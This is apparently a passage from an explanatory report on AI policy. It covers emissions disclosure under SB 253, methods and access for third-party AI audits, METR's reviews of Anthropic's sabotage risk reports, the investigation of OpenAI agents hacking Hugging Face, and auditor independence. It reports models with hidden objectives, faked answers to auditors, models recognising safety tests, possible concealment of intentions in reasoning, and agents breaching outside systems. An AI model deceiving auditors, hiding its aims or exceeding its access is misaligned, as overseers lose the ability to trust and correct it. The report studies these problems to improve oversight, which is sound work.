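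SB 253 requires limited assurance from the first year. For this, an outside firm questions staff, compares the figures with other data and states whether it has noticed anything that suggests a serious error. Reasonable assurance takes more work, such as tracing totals back to meter readings and bills, and ends in an opinion on whether the figures are fair. The law requires it for scope 1 and 2 from 2030, according to Terrascope's *SB 253 compliance roadmap*, a guide from a company that sells carbon-accounting software. The guide also puts the maximum penalty at $500,000 per reporting year, which is small for a company with a billion dollars in revenue.

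The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state air regulator, relaxed the rules for the first year. According to its official guidance, *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), CARB accepts reports with or without assurance. Companies that were neither collecting emissions data nor planning to in December 2024 are asked for a letter saying so instead of figures. An AI developer that had never measured its emissions could therefore send only a letter, so the first reports may lack figures for the companies outsiders knew least about.

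What companies enter on CARB's reporting platform will become public, except for contact details, according to Deloitte's *California Air Resources Board Releases Resources Related to SB 253 Reporting*. CARB is still writing the assurance rules for 2027 and later. They will need to protect auditors' independence as well as set how thorough the checks must be, since auditors in Gujarat, India, under-reported pollution when the factories they inspected chose and paid them.

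The EU places a similar duty on large companies, also with limited assurance. Lawmakers have narrowed the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover.

### The appeals court ruling

SB 253 was also meant to require companies to report scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and other indirect sources, starting in 2027. Business groups sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first deadline, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled partly for each side.

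The Ninth Circuit let scope 1 and 2 reporting under SB 253 go ahead. It treated the reports as factual statements about a company's own operations that investors can use, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Laws that compel such commercial speech face a less demanding test.

The court held that the scope 3 requirement is probably unconstitutional, because those emissions come from other businesses and have only a weak link to investors' decisions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that the judges doubted the accuracy of the data, since companies would have to collect figures from suppliers or rely on industry averages. California had also given the court no evidence that scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. A companion law, SB 261, which requires companies to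 report their climate-related financial risks, is probably unconstitutional as well.

This preliminary ruling assessed which claims are likely to succeed, so the scope 1 and 2 duty could still be blocked. A lower court must now decide whether the scope 3 provision is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it is not, the court could block the whole law.

### Why a company total cannot show what one AI product emits

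Eric Masanet, a professor who studies the footprint of data centres, told Marketplace that technology companies' reports do not list AI separately. Google's total, for example, covers search, email, video and cloud customers as well as its Gemini assistant. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so a single company total could combine the turbines' emissions with those from rocket launches.

Rented computing causes a bigger problem because it takes emissions out of the developer's scope 2 figure. Suppose a developer's models use a billion kilowatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 350 g of CO₂e per kWh, or 350,000 tonnes in total. If the developer rents the computing, it might report only 3,000 tonnes from its offices, while the cloud company reports the 350,000 tonnes combined with its other customers' emissions. The developer's scope 3 report would have included the 350,000 tonnes, so the appeals court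 ruling matters more for AI developers that rent their computing than for those that own it.

Even a company that sold only AI would report a single total covering its research, its free chatbot and its business customers. In 2026, CARB also lets companies use any credible source for the carbon intensity of their electricity and only encourages them to name it. Two companies with identical servers could therefore report different totals.

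Reporting a product's footprint would need a separate rule. Wherever the computing takes place, the rule could require the developer to state the energy used for training and for a year of use, the number of requests, and the method for dividing up shared equipment. Cloud companies already track their customers' use to bill them, so they could supply much of the data.

### Does disclosure lower emissions?

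The appeals court accepted studies finding that mandatory scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. The business groups had argued that there was no evidence that the California laws would meaningfully cut emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025).

Research on older industries supports an effect of that size. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared British companies that had to disclose their emissions from 2013 with similar European companies that did not. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found that US power plants cut their emission rates by 7% after they had to report to a federal programme. However, owners that also had plants outside the programme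 shifted some emissions to those plants.

AI developers could do something similar without moving any machines, by renting computing instead of owning it. There is also no comparable study of AI companies, whose electricity use is growing much faster than that of the industries in these studies. If a company's emissions would otherwise have grown by 50%, an 8% reduction from that level would still leave them 38% higher than before. Disclosure may slow the growth in emissions, but the evidence gives no reason to expect disclosure to stop it.

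### Secrecy and cost

Supporters of disclosure also argue that public claims about AI need public evidence, whether or not disclosure lowers emissions. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one California almond. Becker (2026) reports in *California data centers face water use disclosure rules as AI demand grows* that limited data makes the industry's water use hard to verify. An almond takes about 12 litres by a common estimate, so Altman's comparison implies roughly 0.3 mL per query. That figure may be right for cooling water alone, but outsiders can't tell what it includes.

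Companies object that detailed figures could help competitors work out their capacity and their customers' plans, and could expose critical infrastructure to attack. This objection is strongest for customer data and hourly loads, and much weaker for a site's yearly total, since the utility already knows it and anyone can photograph the cooling equipment from the air. Regulators could publish each site's total a year late and keep the customers' shares confidential. Residents would learn far more than from a statewide total, and competitors would learn little about current plans.

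The cost objection also depends on what companies have to report. Operators already have electricity bills and fuel receipts, and CARB accepts reports that companies prepared for other purposes. California's lawmakers also reduced the burden by replacing the monthly filings in an earlier version of AB 1577 with yearly ones. Scope 3 reporting is less reliable and costs more, because a company may have to question thousands of suppliers. For AI, a narrower duty to report rented computing would capture much of what scope 3 would have added, and developers would need to ask only a few cloud companies.

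## How is a third-party audit carried out, and how much access does it need?

A third-party auditor agrees on a scope and criteria, obtains access, gathers and tests evidence, reaches a judgement, reports it and checks what the organisation does next. The access needed depends on the question the auditor has to answer. The system's outputs are often enough to measure whether it treats two groups differently, but an auditor usually has to look inside the model or the company to find out whether a developer is hiding something.

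### From scope to follow-up

Suppose the invented city council hires an auditor to check the welfare office's ranking system. The council allows the system to select honest foreign nationals no more than 1.25 times as often as honest citizens.

The auditor and the council first agree on what the audit covers, such as which version of the model, which months of claims, and whether to examine what investigators do with the scores. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the auditor use a questionnaire or staff interviews at this stage to learn how the system works and whether anyone has tested it for bias. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets an organisation formally meet a commitment while critical risks go unexamined, so they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find a problem.

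The next step is to set the criteria. According to Lam and colleagues, each criterion must be precise enough for a clear yes or no, based on evidence the auditor can obtain. Even the council's limit leaves open who counts as honest, which period the rates cover and how to classify people with two nationalities. These points are best settled before anyone sees a result, because afterwards either side could choose the definition that suits it. No detailed set of criteria is generally accepted for the most capable general-purpose models, so auditors have to assemble one from laws, standards and the developer's own commitments.

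Once auditors have access, they can gather evidence in two ways. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests, for example by feeding past claims to the ranking model. In an indirect verification, the office runs the tests and the auditor checks the records to see whether it ran them properly. Lam and colleagues, who were all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, base their procedure on indirect verification. They say it is efficient for organisations with their own testing teams, and that auditors who run the tests themselves may not be independent enough to judge them. But they accept that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who only reads the office's records may never learn about a test the office chose not to run or record. Repeating a sample of the office's tests and adding a few new ones would reduce that risk with a moderate amount of extra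 work.

The auditor must confirm that the version being tested is the one in use, with the same threshold and settings, and that the test cases resemble real claims. A developer that sees the test questions can train the model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest hiding marker text among the questions so that an auditor can detect whether a model was trained on them.

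The auditor then compares the evidence with the criteria and drafts a finding. The office may correct factual errors and respond, and the final record should include any objections. Brundage and colleagues say the report should state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, how confident it is in its conclusions, and what the organisation should fix. The organisation's board gets the full version, and the public may get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. However, Lam and colleagues found that most auditing efforts publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

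If the ranking system fails, the auditor should return to test the vendor's repaired model. Even a pass can go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that downgrade automatically after an important change, such as a new model version.

### Auditing a model, a system in use or an organisation

A model can pass an audit while the system around it does harm. A vendor's model might select citizens and foreign nationals for investigation at equal rates, while investigators hold up foreign nationals' payments for longer. Auditors who examined only the model would miss this, but auditors who examined the system in use could find it by following claims through to payment. Auditors examining the vendor as an organisation would ask who can stop a release, what happens to complaints and which other versions of the model exist.

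*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for auditing systems throughout their development and use. The auditor interviews everyone from managers and developers to users and the people affected, rates the system and how the organisation built it against a table of good practice, and recommends improvements. The researchers tried the method on a document-labelling tool at a large private company and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that it identifies problems specific to each system, but they tested their own method on only two systems and did not try to show that better processes lead to better outcomes.

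Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of frontier developers should cover the whole company. They describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest:

- The auditor examines the best-known model, while the company uses a riskier one internally.
- The company changes the filters, tools or instructions around a model after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out as an agent in many small steps.
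- The company protects its public service well but stores the model where thieves could copy it.

Auditors would therefore look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of the company's chip use, for example, could reveal a large undisclosed training run. This broader audit costs more and relies on vaguer criteria. An auditor can check the 1.25 limit with arithmetic but has no similar test for a careless safety culture.

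### What auditors can ask to see

Many AI models are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, and each layer produces intermediate results, called activations. An auditor with white-box access can see both the weights and the activations, one with black-box access can see neither, and grey-box access is anything in between.

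| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Behaviour in the cases tried |
| Scores behind the outputs | The probability or raw score for each answer | How close a decision was |
| Internal workings | Activations, weights, or permission to retrain the model | Hidden abilities or aims, and signs of faked answers |
| Training data | Some or all of the examples the model learned from | Skewed or private data, and test questions the model has already seen |
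| Documents and records | Risk assessments, incident reports, minutes and computing logs | Whether the company followed its own rules |
| Staff | Interviews, preferably in private | Gaps between written policy and daily practice |

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only the same access as any customer as of December 2025. Stephen Casper and co-authors had argued against relying on such access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Tests of outputs cover only the inputs the auditor tries, so they can miss an ability or aim that none of those inputs triggers. An auditor who sees only outputs will also find it hard to tell a safe model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. An auditor who can switch off the filter can see what would happen if it failed.

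Some experimental evidence supports giving auditors deeper access. In a 2025 exercise, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to the model's outputs did not. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, doubts that this result is strong evidence about harder cases. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, and that auditors might still miss rarer or subtler faults.

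Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and people's private data. Even black-box access carries some risk, because outsiders have used it to work out features of a model's design, extract its training data and train cheaper imitations. Stolen weights would be worse, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Privacy law also restricts who may see some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some technical information.

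These objections justify controlling auditors' access more than they justify refusing it. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on its monitored devices, and companies can split sensitive material among them so that no one sees all of it. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already work under similar rules. Engineers have also tested software that lets an auditor examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as financial auditors do.

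### How much more access is worth

The debate has mostly been about how much auditors can see of a model's inner workings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also asked how much data and computing power auditors need, and whether one resource can replace another. They simulated three audits. In each, the auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained on examples with known answers.

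The researchers varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. They started with access to the model's output, then added the score behind it and finally the activations, beginning with the layer nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries, or the number of recorded replies in the audit of language models, and computing power by the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for different combinations that performed equally well, which would show that an auditor could substitute one resource for another.

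The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, and the probes estimated each model's gap using 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the outputs, so the main difficulty is getting enough of them.

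More files would also help an auditor of the welfare office's ranking model much more than seeing the model's weights. Suppose the auditor runs the files of 500 honest citizens and 500 honest foreign nationals through the model. At the true rates of 2% and 4%, the system would select about 10 citizens and 20 foreign nationals. With so few cases, the real ratio between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 4, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the system breaks the 1.25 limit. With 5,000 files from each group, the range narrows to between 1.6 and 2.5, and the system clearly fails.

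In the second task, the probes had to detect a cheating developer. When the auditor submitted a case, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar case with the opposite result. A bank could do this to look fair by answering a query about a rejected applicant with the approval it would give to someone similar. The researchers used 1,500 small models and scored the probes by how often they rated a random faked answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

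Probes given only the outputs scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69. More queries improved the score up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

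The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took replies from a public collection in which some instructions told the models to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model wrongly answered a question that it otherwise got right. Adding the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 100 replies and one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than probes with 3,000 replies and no layers, which scored 0.90. Probes with both 3,000 replies and one layer scored 0.98.

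| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect faked answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries | Little effect beyond the smallest probes |
| Detect lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one layer, then hardly at all | Score rises by 0.17 without layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

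The value of access also varied between language models. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral's model but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. For Mistral's model, unlike the others, more data could make up for the missing layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, a model deliberately changes its usual answer after a user states a harmful purpose. For two models, the probes detected this lie at close to chance. More data often made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features specific to the original lies. Even an auditor with excellent access could therefore overestimate how well a probe detects the lies that matter.

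Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. Auditors and developers can then negotiate over the combination. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret could offer a fairness auditor many more queries, but an auditor looking for faked answers would need internal access no matter how many queries were allowed. A fairness audit based on outputs is reliable only if the outputs are genuine, so an auditor who does not trust the developer may need some internal access even for a simple comparison of groups.

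The audits were simulations in which the researchers knew the correct answers and trained the probes for the first two tasks on more than a thousand similar models. A real auditor usually has one model and doesn't know the correct answers. The models in those tasks were also tiny, with five inputs each, and the faked answers all came from one method of cheating. Better audit techniques might achieve more with the same resources. The order of importance for each task is plausible, but the exact numbers are not a sound basis for a legal minimum.

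The study also did not test access to weights, training data, documents or staff, all of which auditors ask for, so it cannot settle the broader argument for white-box access. It measured computing power only as the size of a small probe, so its finding that larger probes rarely helped to detect lies or faked answers does not mean that auditors of frontier models need little computing power.

### Four levels of assurance

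Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, some internal documents, company statements | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
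| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Partial access to internal workings, samples of logs and training data, staff in several departments | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models, training data, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
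| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may use every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying arms-control treaties, and suggest it could one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

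They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. The costs are loose estimates, but even the highest are small compared with what leading developers spend on training, so a lack of access and skilled auditors is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money.

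### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. This classification is not fully independent, because three of the paper's authors worked at METR. Anthropic had written a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Between August and October 2025, METR examined the argument and its supporting evidence.

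Anthropic gave METR the full report, an internal review of it and sample data from its safety tests. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model had no important abilities METR didn't know about. To check the company's answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

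A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, since a model under such pressure might learn to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first said that the pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that this might be wrong. An auditor who could only query the model would probably not have discovered the possible error.

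METR could not verify some information, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It agreed that the risk was low but listed nine minor and three significant problems with Anthropic's reasoning. An earlier draft had listed 17 minor and six significant problems, many of which Anthropic had since dealt with. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes.

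METR later reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. It disclosed, for instance, that an automated check for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that staff had looked through these themselves. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible. But it had two major disagreements with the reasoning. It thought the safety tests might be less reliable because the model could recognise them as tests, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. That evidence came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's own employees.

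METR (2026) adds that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The review therefore relied partly on evidence that was not available before the release.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Goyal and colleagues note that the breach fell outside California's reporting rules for frontier developers, which cover a narrow range of incidents. Outside investigators worked on terms they negotiated with OpenAI.

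METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
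- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether the company should have prevented it.

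OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company itself investigated why the safeguards had failed and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Fortune reports that OpenAI's account showed that its monitoring was inadequate. This admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their work cannot show whether the admission was complete.

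The findings also depended on which data OpenAI provided. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. This led them to expand and revise their report considerably. On the third visit, for example, they learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published a less accurate account.

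Even then, the investigators couldn't read everything, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to have AI agents analyse the material, but the agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. They also couldn't query the main model behind the breach, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could study that model's records but not test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

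OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version had more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from what the report points out. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They say they stand by their conclusions, but that some decisions about the text were influenced by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders.

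Different terms would have helped with only some of these problems. A wider scope would have let the investigators examine the safeguards, and a full set of transcripts at the start would have prevented their early mistakes, but they would still have needed much more time to review the volume of material. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. Developers and investigators could agree on the scope, data and publication rights for both kinds of investigation before an incident, when neither side knows which questions will be embarrassing.

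## Does it matter who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor?

Who chooses and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in India in which audit firms reported pollution far more truthfully when the factories no longer hired them. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI audits. The newest American laws on AI auditors forbid the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

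### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

Suppose the vendor of the invented welfare office's ranking system has to hire an auditor every year, and the auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year. The auditor expects to keep the client for five more years if the system passes and to lose it if the system fails, so a pass is worth $50,000. If it wrongly passes the system and is found out, it loses $500,000 in other business. A false pass is therefore profitable if the chance of discovery is 2%, an expected loss of $10,000, but not if it is 20%, an expected loss of $100,000. A regulator could also remove the $50,000 reward by choosing the auditor each year instead of leaving the choice to the vendor.

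An auditor can favour a client without lying, for example by accepting a narrow scope or by reading a vague criterion generously. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also describe a 2011 study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

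An auditor's need to protect its reputation may not be enough to keep it strict. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which supports AI audits, gives Arthur Andersen as an example of how much auditors depend on their reputations. The accounting firm collapsed because it had approved the energy company Enron's books. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them. A reputation for strictness can also lose an auditor business if clients are looking for a lenient one.

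### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hire and pay. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed an inaccurate report. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the required measurements. Taking them cost about $800 at a typical plant, but plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit.

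Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
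- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks, from about $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. There, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to do this. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants under the new arrangement, by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest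 plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared these firms' work under each system and found a similar improvement. The arrangement had therefore changed how auditors behaved, and the result did not depend on attracting more honest ones.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Without backchecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business. If the fee were too low, auditors would skip measurements. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

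### More inspections, and what factory auditors report

The same four economists also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they report doubling the inspection rate for a random group of Gujarat plants, which improved compliance only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra visits, which were assigned at random, than on the visits they chose themselves. The economists estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

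Random choice is useful for assigning auditors and for picking reports to re-check, because neither the auditor nor the company can steer or predict the result. It is less suited to deciding which parts of an AI company to examine. For that, an auditor should mostly follow warning signs, such as incident reports or staff complaints, and add some random checks to find problems nobody suspects.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when the same person had audited the factory before, and when the audit team was all male, less experienced or less trained. The study was observational, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may simply run better factories. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment,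 and the result on repeat visits suggests that changing the individual auditors may matter more than changing the audit firm.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The same basic incentive applies to AI audits, since a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor next year. Low fees could also cause the same trouble as in Gujarat, because an auditor who skips tests can charge less.

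Backchecks would work well for some AI audits. A second auditor could run the welfare office's ranking model on the same claims and compare the selection rates with the first auditor's. A judgement that a frontier developer manages its risks responsibly is much harder to re-check, because two careful auditors could disagree. A backcheck could still cover factual points, such as whether the company ran a safety test and on which version of the model.

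Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are few frontier AI developers and few organisations able to audit them. Anyone assigning auditors at random would therefore have few to choose from, and researchers would struggle to measure the effect.

More truthful audits may also have less effect on AI companies than they had on plants in Gujarat. There, the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it often penalised plants when it had evidence of a violation. Illinois's 2026 law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law requires to be audited. Publishing the audits might add pressure from customers and investors, which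 the Gujarat experiment did not test.

### What the new laws say about independence

Illinois, California and Virginia all passed laws on third-party AI auditors in 2026, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. The table compares how the laws and the accord treat auditor independence.

| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses and pays? | Main rules on independence | Key date |
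|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | The developer | No financial interest in each other; the fee cannot depend on the result | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | The assessed company may | State criteria on conflicts and outside control; the fee cannot depend on the result | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | The audited company may | No conflicting interests, no auditing one's own work, limits on changing sides | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
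| Virginia HB 797 | No | Undecided | A state commission will make recommendations | A bill is possible in early 2027 |
| White House accord | No, a voluntary commitment | The developer | None defined | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with affiliated companies, have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Each year they must also hire a third party to audit whether they have complied. Both requirements start on the same day, so the first audits may have little history to examine, although California has required similar plans since January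 2026.

The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", assess the developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The audit provisions do not require auditors to be licensed or their work to be re-checked, and they do not limit how long one auditor may serve.

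Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer decides what to remove, but only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Even under Gujarat's old system, the regulator received the whole report. But the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some.

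California has set rules for AI auditors but doesn't require AI companies to hire them. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses but must be free of that company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for instance over a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

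California's SB 813 gives developers a reason to want an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer would benefit from that evidence even if the auditor had been lenient, so the reliability of the audits depends largely on how strictly the agency supervises the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that do them.

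The second California law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. From 2029, auditors must register before they sell or carry out such an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law and its earlier drafts, they may not assess systems they helped to design, assign people who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law lets them join the company as soon as the audit is finished, so an auditor hoping for a job there might hesitate to write a harsh report.

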